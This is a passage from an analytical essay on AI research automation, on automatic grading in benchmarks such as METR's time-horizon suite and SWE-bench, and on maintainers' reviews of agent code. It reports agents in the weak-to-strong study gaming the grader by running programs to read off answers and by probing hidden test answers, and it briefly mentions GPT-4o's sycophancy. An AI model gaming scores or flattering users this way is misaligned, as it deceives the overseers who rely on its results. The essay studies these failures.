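where a is the direct effect of A on its own rate of improvement, b is the effect of narrow AI capabilities on that rate, and c is the effect of A on those capabilities. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If E stays above 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, and growth keeps accelerating. Broad capabilities don't appear in the formula. Kapoor and Narayanan can therefore be right that narrow progress need not become broad, even if the narrow progress is explosive. The paper also allows that it might eventually spill over into harder-to-verify tasks.

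A fixed bottleneck would weaken this feedback. Under Amdahl's law with g = 0.6, making agents 1% faster at first speeds up research by 0.6%. Once agents are ten times as fast as people, another 1% speeds it up by only 0.13%, and at a hundred times, by 0.015%. The acceleration would fade unless agents took over more of the work. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors list several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

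### Whether gradable work is enough

One reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that people can go on supplying the judgment. The LessWrong essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI companies can speed up research a great deal by shortening researchers' feedback loops. Agents could turn instructions into code, look for bugs, run experiments and flag anything that looks wrong, and developers have clear ways to train them to do all of this. Anthropic similarly argues that if setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work, and progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste.

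If people's share of the work is 5%, Amdahl's law allows up to a twentyfold speed-up. But the share may not stay at 5%, because a researcher who runs twenty times as many experiments also has twenty times as many results to judge. Anthropic has already had this problem with code, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more.

Running more experiments might also substitute for choosing well, if experiments are cheap. In the earlier example of a team with ten ideas, a researcher with good taste included the best idea 40% of the time when choosing two. Someone picking at random could match that by trying four. Taste therefore saves two experiments. That matters a great deal if each experiment occupies all the team's machines for a week, but very little if each costs a few dollars.

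Agents save researchers time on experiments, but the experiments still need computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well research labor can substitute for computing power, and its two models gave different answers. Running more experiments may also not produce more variety. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on automated research into robot navigation, argues that an agent that keeps only changes that improve a metric tends to end up making small refinements to its current best version.

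Another reply is that much of AI progress comes from improving fixed metrics. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic cautions against treating it as a real-world training speed-up.

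Agents excel at this kind of work. But noticing a failure is sometimes the hard part, as when OpenAI's tests did not detect GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Nine agents and a fixed metric

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favor of cheap experiments. It gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

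The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR). Let W be the weak model's accuracy, C the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S its accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 65%, the method has recovered a quarter of the gap between W and C. Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each training run took less than two hours.

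Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

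The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They had about seven times as many working hours as the two researchers (assuming eight-hour days), and the researchers were tuning existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Still, the difference is very large, and the agents designed their own experiments.

Before the agents started, people had chosen the problem, metric, models and datasets, and had written code for the baseline methods. Anthropic acknowledges in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its summary of the study, that the team deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective measure of success. People also gave each agent a different, intentionally vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times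 the human score.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On a coding task, the agents were supposed to train the strong model to judge whether programs were correct, but they ran the programs and read off the answers instead. They also worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries that they detected, so even here people had to check what the automatic scores meant.

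The best method carried over fairly well to new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method the team tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. The team tried only one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance, and the team suspects that it applied the idea badly.

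Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste or "just diversity", and Anthropic suggests that agents might "brute force" discoveries that would otherwise take a researcher with very good taste. The experiment supports this for problems where trials take few resources and the metric is trustworthy. Brute force helps less with deciding whether a result is real, because more trials give agents more chances to find a misleading score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help with problems whose outcomes can't be graded.

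A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), suggests that agents may not need people to choose their starting ideas. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

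People still chose the benchmarks, usually three to five for each kind of behavior. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But when Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

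## What benchmark builders record about their tasks

A paper that introduces a benchmark normally explains how its builders score each task, so readers can see how the need for automatic grading has shaped the tasks. In some of these papers, builders criticize benchmarks as sharply as any outsider, because they know the weaknesses of their own work. Builders write much less about the tasks they rejected.

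### Six grading rules

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon with a suite of 170 tasks. Seven came from RE-Bench, METR's earlier benchmark of research engineering, the programming and optimization side of machine learning research. The team also tried its method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in open-source software whose builders had kept only those that a program could check. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules of MLE-bench, in which OpenAI turned 75 competitions from the data science site Kaggle into tasks for agents. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 machine learning problems from research papers and compares the benchmark with several others, including PostTrainBench, which tests whether an agent can improve language models by training them further.

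| Benchmark | What the agent does | What the grader computes | What the author decided in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Improves a weak solution to a research engineering problem | One metric, such as loss or running time, scaled against the starting solution and a reference solution | The problem, the metric and the starting code |
| MLE-bench | Trains a model and submits its predictions | The competition's metric on hidden answers, compared with past medal scores | What to predict, from which data, and how good is good enough |
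| METR's time-horizon suite | Completes a task in software, cybersecurity, machine learning or general reasoning | Pass or fail, using a threshold where the score is continuous | The instructions, the starting files and the threshold |
| SWE-bench Verified | Changes a program's code to fix a reported problem | Whether the project's tests pass | Which problem to fix and what the tests require |
| PostTrainBench | Trains four language models further | The models' scores on five benchmarks | The models, and the five benchmarks that define improvement |
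| AIRS-Bench | Writes code, with no starting solution, to train and test a model | One metric, usually on hidden answers, compared with the best published result | The problem, the dataset and the metric |

In all six, the author sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent. When goals compete, the author also decides how to balance them. One eight-hour task in METR's suite is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast while preserving everything it does. A team with this problem at work might give up a minor feature for a large gain in speed, or decide that ten times as fast was enough, but here the author has already made both decisions.

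Lupidi and colleagues say that their tasks cover the full research lifecycle, from generating ideas to analyzing experiments. Agents start without any solution code, so they have to think of an approach, try it and work out why it fell short. An agent that keeps running pointless experiments will probably score poorly, so the score does depend partly on choosing well what to try next. But the grader usually receives only a file of predictions. A careful analysis that led nowhere earns no credit, and a good score can come from good choices or from a large number of attempts. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, reached a medal score in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight attempts at each competition, it reached one at least once in 34.1% of cases, about double the rate, although the model's judgment had not improved.

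Checking against hidden answers also replaces part of the work of deciding whether a result is real. The researchers who studied spurious rewards had to suspect a good score and then think of control experiments. MLE-bench sets aside data for the final check, and a program runs that check. Ding and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind certify an output but not the method behind it, because an agent that gets a high score by accident receives the same mark as one that reasoned correctly. RE-Bench summarizes attempts by their best score, which luck can raise, and Zhang and colleagues caution that someone would have to measure a noisy best score again to learn how good the solution is.

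### From a score to pass or fail

Many forecasts start from METR's suite of 170 tasks. It contains 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's collection of longer software tasks, 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, and the 7 RE-Bench tasks. Most of the 170 are graded pass or fail. The others give a continuous score, which METR converts to pass or fail by setting a threshold at human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. For HCAST, it is the target that METR also gave to the people who tried the task.

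Suppose a task begins with a model whose loss is 4.0, people lower it to 3.0 on average, and an agent passes only if it does at least as well. An agent that reaches 3.1 then gets the same score as one whose code crashes, and adjusting a few settings to reach 2.99 counts as much as reaching 2.0 with a new idea. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that on the harder tasks this rule gave most of the models' partial progress a score of zero. It also lowered the headline result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes under pass-or-fail scoring and nearly two hours under continuous scoring. METR preferred the lower figure because, on most tasks, earning half of the available score on average is easier than matching people half of the time.

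With a pass or fail for every run, METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, which METR usually takes to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The fitted number h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1 and a success rate of roughly 20% on a four-hour task.

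The formula predicts a task's difficulty from its length alone, so two four-hour tasks get the same prediction even if one has a clear target and the other leaves the agent to guess what a good answer looks like.

Kwa and colleagues list automatic scoring first among the differences between their tasks and real ones. They say it constrains, for example, the format of a solution, and that such constraints "tend to reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". Their tasks also involve no other agents, few scarce resources, and few mistakes with serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts.

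### Do agents improve more slowly on messy tasks?

METR tried to measure how much these differences matter. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on sixteen features that make work messier, and each feature a task had added one point to its messiness score. The features fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Success is hard to judge | Scoring is not fully automatic; the instructions leave important parts of the scoring unclear; the result must be useful in ways the instructions do not state; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer; causes are hard to tell apart |
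| Mistakes are expensive | A resource runs out; the agent cannot easily start again; a permanent mistake is likely; an opponent exploits weak play |
| The setting is realistic or unfamiliar | The task comes from real life; the environment changes by itself; several processes need coordinating in real time; the agent must find new information; the situation is unusual |
| The agent must change itself | It modifies itself or its tools; it makes itself better at a wide range of tasks |

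Speed can be an unstated requirement. If a task asks for a good small language model but specifies only its loss, an agent could satisfy the instructions with a model that takes a minute to produce each token. METR counts a task as having unstated requirements only if a program or a person checks whether the result is useful.

The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

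Agents did worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' actual success rate on each HCAST task with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8% lower. The paper describes the gap between actual and predicted rates as a proportion of the predicted rate in one place and as a simple difference in another. For a task with a predicted success rate of 50%, one more point of messiness would therefore correspond to a success rate of either 46% or 42%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these gaps.

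Transcripts of the agents' work suggest that some tasks were hard for their length partly because agents couldn't freely test their answers. In two of the hardest by this measure, agents had to identify a hidden mathematical function, but each test of a guess used up a limited resource, so they often couldn't tell whether their answer was right.

The size of the effect is uncertain. METR chose features that it expected to trouble the models of the time, so its ratings may exaggerate how much messiness matters in general and may predict the performance of later models less well. Messy tasks also tended to be long, and the suite contained very few short, messy tasks that could help separate the effect of messiness from that of length.

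But METR found that agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign that progress on the messier tasks had leveled off. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points from the beginning of 2023.

This is the best reply the critics have received, because a forecast depends far more on the speed of progress than on its starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, an AI system with a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would arrive about 4.8 years after o1. It would arrive 0.6 years later if the true horizon on real work were only half as long, but 4.8 years later if horizons doubled half as fast. To justify expecting a long delay, critics therefore need evidence of slower progress, not just of worse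 performance. METR looked for such evidence, using several features that critics emphasize, and didn't find it.

The reply covers only tasks with a messiness score of 8 or lower. The first feature in the table, scoring that is not fully automatic, hardly varies within the suite because a program scores every task, although one RE-Bench task forbids certain functions in a way that the grader can't fully enforce. The comparison between messier and tidier tasks is therefore almost entirely among tasks that a program can grade. A task could also score 8 by being realistic, unfamiliar and unforgiving, without any of the five features that make success hard to judge, so two tasks with the same messiness score may need very different amounts of judgment.

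The trend might also change for work that a program can't score, because of how models are trained. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning based on outcomes may explain why horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024. Like RLVR, this training needs a grader but doesn't need tasks to be tidy. If it drives much of the progress, messy and tidy tasks that can be graded should improve together, as METR found, while ungradable work might still fall behind. METR's result isn't evidence for or against such a lag, because its suite contains no ungradable work.

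METR's straight line can't be extended to tasks with much higher scores. If each point lowers the success rate by 8%, a task with a score of 15 would have a success rate close to zero, or below zero if the 8% means percentage points. A negative success rate is impossible, so the relationship has to change somewhere. Kwa and colleagues conclude that their checks found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they don't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

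### Why builders keep to automatic grading

Lupidi and colleagues argue that benchmarks drove machine learning's rapid progress, and that research agents should advance in the same way. They also say a "reviewing crisis" in the field shows the limits of human judgment about research quality. The two NeurIPS committees that disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions are good evidence for this view.

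In MLRC-Bench, agents develop methods for seven machine learning research competitions. Zhang and colleagues report that ratings of the methods' novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods worked. The ratings may still have been accurate, since a novel method can fail. But a benchmark builder who wants to know whether agents improve anything has reason to prefer measured performance to novelty ratings.

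This defense supports the choice of grader better than the choice of tasks. If reviewers are unreliable, readers should be wary of their scores, but that doesn't mean a program's score on other tasks shows how well it would do the work that only reviewers could have judged. AIRS-Bench also depends on human judgment at an earlier stage. Its problems come from published papers and preprints, so researchers had already decided that the questions were worth asking and that the metrics were a sensible way to answer them.

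How reliable people are also depends on who does the grading. As a check on its main results, METR took five real issues from one of its own code repositories without requiring that a program could check the solutions. It asked people to grade solutions by AI models and by outside programmers as they would grade a colleague's proposed change:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, and in need of fundamental rework |
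| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before anyone can merge it |
| 0.75 | Good enough to merge, with small flaws |
| 1 | Ready to merge as it is |

The correlation between contractors' scores was only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for the repository's own maintainers. The maintainers also graded faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution to the contractors' eight. At that speed, a maintainer would need about 58 hours to grade 1,000 runs, which is burdensome but not unreasonable. But the maintainers knew the code well and had solved most of the issues themselves in 20 minutes or less, advantages that someone judging a new research paper doesn't have.

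METR argues that its results matter whether or not they carry over to real work. If they do, its trend implies that AI systems will be able to automate a month of human software development before 2032. If they don't, benchmarks such as HCAST may be a poor basis for forecasts, and researchers may need more realistic ones. This argument is reasonable, but it becomes harder to act on as agents improve, because measuring longer time horizons requires longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that realistic, difficult tasks often have success criteria so complex that people have to do the grading. The best time horizon was about an hour when they wrote this, and about 12 hours by early 2026.

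### How common each kind of grading is

Programs still do most of the grading in benchmarks of machine learning experiments. A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the protocols of six such benchmarks, including MLE-bench, RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench, and all six base their main scores on a metric that a program computes. Language models grade more often in neighboring categories. At least four of the survey's seven benchmarks of scientific coding and data analysis use one for some of the scoring. The survey is selective, so these counts are only a rough guide to common practice.

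Among benchmarks of whole research projects, AIRS-Bench and ResearchGym score each task with a metric, while MLR-Bench uses LLM judges with rubrics. AstaBench, a suite of scientific research tests, includes projects in which the grader compares the agent's report, code and other output with a list of required steps. In 16% of these assessments, the report appeared to satisfy a requirement but the code or other output contradicted it, which a grader reading only the report would have missed.

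*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of how reliable LLM judges are, finds that benchmark builders also increasingly use them in tests of agents that search for sources and write reports, to grade more work than experts could review.

Developers of new research systems ask people to judge results more often than benchmark builders do. Ding and colleagues read 26 papers closely, 24 of them about working systems, and recorded how each evaluated its results. Many used several methods.

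| Method | Papers (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 17 |
| Benchmark or task score | 16 |
| LLM reviewer | 16 |
| Acceptance at a workshop or other venue | 4 |
| Real-world or laboratory use | 2 |

Only five of the 26 evaluations included neither a person nor an LLM reviewer. Benchmarks probably differ because they have to grade every new model for years, while a developer can ask a few experts to look at one system's output once. But human involvement doesn't guarantee a strong test. Ding and colleagues argue that an expert's reading, like a benchmark score, mostly shows that a system completed its task, not that its scientific claims are valid. They find that independent checks are weakest at the start of research, when someone decides what is worth studying, and at the end, when someone decides whether a result is real.

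Even work that seems to call for human judgment is often scored by a formula. *AGC-Bench* (2026) collects 78 creativity benchmarks. Of these, 58 take their main score from a formula such as exact matching or word overlap, 19 from an LLM judge, and one from a model that measures differences in meaning. None uses a human panel's rating as its main score. A collection that researchers want to rerun on each new model would naturally leave out benchmarks that need a human panel, so these numbers may partly reflect the same selection for automatic grading that critics complain about.

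### The tasks that nobody lists

All of these counts describe tasks that builders kept. Papers seldom list the tasks that builders rejected, so it is hard to tell how much judgment-heavy work the need for automatic grading removes.

Some benchmark builders report how many tasks they dropped and why. Lupidi and colleagues created about 100 tasks and kept 20, to make the benchmark tractable and accurate. METR wrote 71 very short tasks for its suite and dropped five because more than one person had failed them. Neither explanation is mainly about whether a program could score the tasks. But Lupidi and colleagues drew their first list from public leaderboards, which rank methods by a metric, so a research question without a metric could not have been among the tasks they kept or discarded.

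*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests agents that build and reuse their own software tools, gives a clearer record. The benchmark has 99 tasks, but its strict score includes only those with an expected output or a purpose-built checking program. The paper reports results on the other tasks separately, and an agent never earns credit for an answer that merely looks plausible. The strict score also leaves out one group of tasks, on coordinating calls to other software, because the checking programs were unfinished. Like the tasks OpenComputer excluded, these are not research tasks, but readers can see what is missing and why.

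Such records cover only tasks that someone had already written, and the gradability requirement probably has most of its effect before that point. A builder who knows that a program must do the scoring is unlikely to spend a week writing a task about choosing a research direction, so there is no rejected task to report. Benchmark papers can show that the rule exists and how it shapes the tasks that pass, but they can't be used to estimate g, the share of research work that a program can grade.

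Researchers might begin to estimate what benchmarks leave out by using METR's messiness ratings, because people can rate work that no benchmark includes. METR rated one such example, writing a research paper, at 9 to 15. Researchers could rate a random sample of the work an AI laboratory does in a month and count how much of it scores above 8. They would need to report the five features about judging success separately, since other features can also produce a high total.

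## The same work graded by programs and by people

Researchers can find out what an automatic grader misses by having a program and a knowledgeable person grade the same work by an agent. If the verdicts differ, the cause must lie in the graders, since the work is the same. The studies that do this are about software, so they apply to research only by analogy. Software should be a favorable case for automatic grading, because programmers can usually agree on whether a program works.

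In an open-source project, anyone can report a problem, called an issue, or submit a code change to fix it. The project's maintainers review the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version. Developers often submit tests along with a fix, and benchmark builders reuse those tests as graders.

### Working code that needed more work

In August 2025, METR gave 18 issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to fix each one. The agent could not see the tests that came with the maintainers' fixes, and it passed all of an issue's tests 38% of the time (± 19 percentage points).

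METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand. They found that a maintainer could not have merged any of them as it stood, although four had passed every test. They estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a typical issue. These are rough guesses, and the maintainers did not make them.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
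|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the core function, the problems were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in attempts that failed them. Four attempts are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the tests measured one goal and gave little information about the others.

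For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores as several units. Its function passed all 26 tests and did exactly what the maintainers' version did. But it came with poor tests and documentation, broke the project's formatting rules and duplicated code already in the library. On another issue, the agent's function returned a value where the maintainers' returned nothing. The instructions didn't make clear which was right, and the tests didn't check.

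The need for automatic grading limited METR's study of its effects, which could only use issues whose original developers had written many good tests. METR warns that this made its sample selective. Such issues may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work, much of which has few tests or none.

### Putting maintainers in charge of the grading

METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with four real maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were small jobs, with original human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the August study.

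METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each change. This precaution matters because reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85% of respondents would not ask for more explanation before accepting a human-written documentation update that had passed its automatic checks, but only 67% would accept an AI-written one on the same terms. The maintainers could still have guessed who wrote each change from the style of the code.

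They could also disagree with each other, or with themselves on another day. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had people judge 52 bug fixes that passed their tests, and reports agreement of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If maintainers turn down a third of the changes that their own projects once merged, some of their rejections of AI-written changes must be noise too. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

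corrected rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its corrected acceptance rate is 50%. The test scores need no correction because all of the merged human changes pass the tests.

The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the correction and 24.2 points higher after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. On those averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of passing solutions before the correction and a little over 40% after it. METR summarizes the rejected share as roughly half.

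The size of the gap depends on the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The correction also allows for maintainers rejecting good work, but not for their accepting bad work, which they sometimes do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make programs faster. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave maintainers no evidence of an improvement. Allowing for such mistakes would lower the agents' corrected rate and widen the gap.

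### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, while other code broke another part of the program or did not fix the reported problem. Better tests could catch many of the functional errors, but the tests were never meant to detect wordy code.

To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about finishing touches, METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The human-written changes met this easier standard about 85% of the time, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

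The maintainers' verdicts could also hide progress that showed up in the test scores. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's code barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of the newer model's failures were less serious. Where the older model's code failed the tests, the newer model's often passed them and fell short only on quality.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

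METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The choice of grader changes the ranking. GPT-5 comes second when graded by tests but ties for last when graded by maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than the Anthropic models'. The individual numbers are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. METR considers the large difference in level solid, but says it can't draw a confident conclusion about the rate of improvement.

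The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports the view of Joel Becker, who worked on the study, that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by the maintainers' standard would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that agents improve as fast by that standard as by the tests, which the study could not establish.

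### One attempt, strict reviewers and older models

The agents had a single attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. This is a good reason not to treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. But the test scores still overstate how much of the agents' work maintainers would merge, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same first attempts.

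Another objection is that large, mature projects have unusually high standards, as METR said about its August results. Plenty of code never faces a strict reviewer. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 changes by developers who used Claude and found that the developers had merged 95% of the changes themselves. For them, working code may be good enough. In March, METR lowered the standard by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a problem in all four passing attempts in August.

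Self-merging also means merge rates on public projects can't replace a review like METR's. Hua used a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to compare the same developers with and without it. The model scored 11 points higher on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro than the best alternative, but the developers' merge rate was only 1.4 points higher when they had it, a difference that chance could explain. Since they merged more than 90% of their changes anyway, usually without anyone else's approval, the result is weak evidence of whether the better model wrote better code.

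The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 on 300 problems. The newer model solved 133 and the older one 108. On the 71 that both solved, the newer model's code was no better on automatic measures of quality, and a comparison of two DeepSeek models gave a similar result. But these measures came from programs that scan code for known kinds of fault, and a maintainer might have noticed improvements the programs missed.

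Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing down the conditions under which they would refuse to merge a solution. Programs check some of these conditions, for example by running the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. An LLM judge checks others, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

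In one task, the agent has to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. Users would see no difference, so the code would pass an ordinary test. It failed the maintainer's criteria because if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place.

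Later models still fall short of these standards fairly often. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% on it. A solution that violates any essential condition scores zero. The 45.5% can't be compared with the 33% in METR's study, because Cognition used different tasks and made them difficult on purpose.

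### When tests reject correct work

Automatic graders also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Its tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the instructions left out. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, and its tests cover all three even though the instructions describe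 only one.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. A model can pass some of them by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the name of a setting from a program's release notes. The tests required that setting, but the instructions did not.

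OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that are too lenient. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

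Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of error on a random sample of 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reports that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and used an LLM judge to decide which solutions were correct, so these rates need outside confirmation. They also cover only whether the code solved the problem. An automatic grader could therefore underestimate how often an agent's code works and still overestimate how often a maintainer would merge it.

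Overly strict tests could also have inflated METR's gap, because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes, covering 27 issues, and found good work on only one issue. Correcting for this made little difference. But METR had not chosen the 31 changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

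### Missed goals and missing tasks

Every task in METR's two studies already had tests. The studies show that an automatic grader can miss important goals even on tasks that meet the requirement for automatic grading. They provide no direct evidence about tasks that benchmark builders left out.

The earlier model of the bias, with g as the gradable share of tasks and p and q as the success rates on gradable and other tasks, assumed that the benchmark measured p accurately. Now let p* be the success rate on the gradable tasks when a qualified person does the grading. The benchmark then overstates the system's true success rate by

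g(p − p*) + (1 − g)(p − q)

The first term is the error from missed goals, and the second is the error from missing tasks. In the earlier example, where g was 0.6, missing tasks made the score 20 points too high. If people graded the gradable tasks 24 points lower than the program did, as in the March study, missed goals would add about 14 points, for a total error of about 34.

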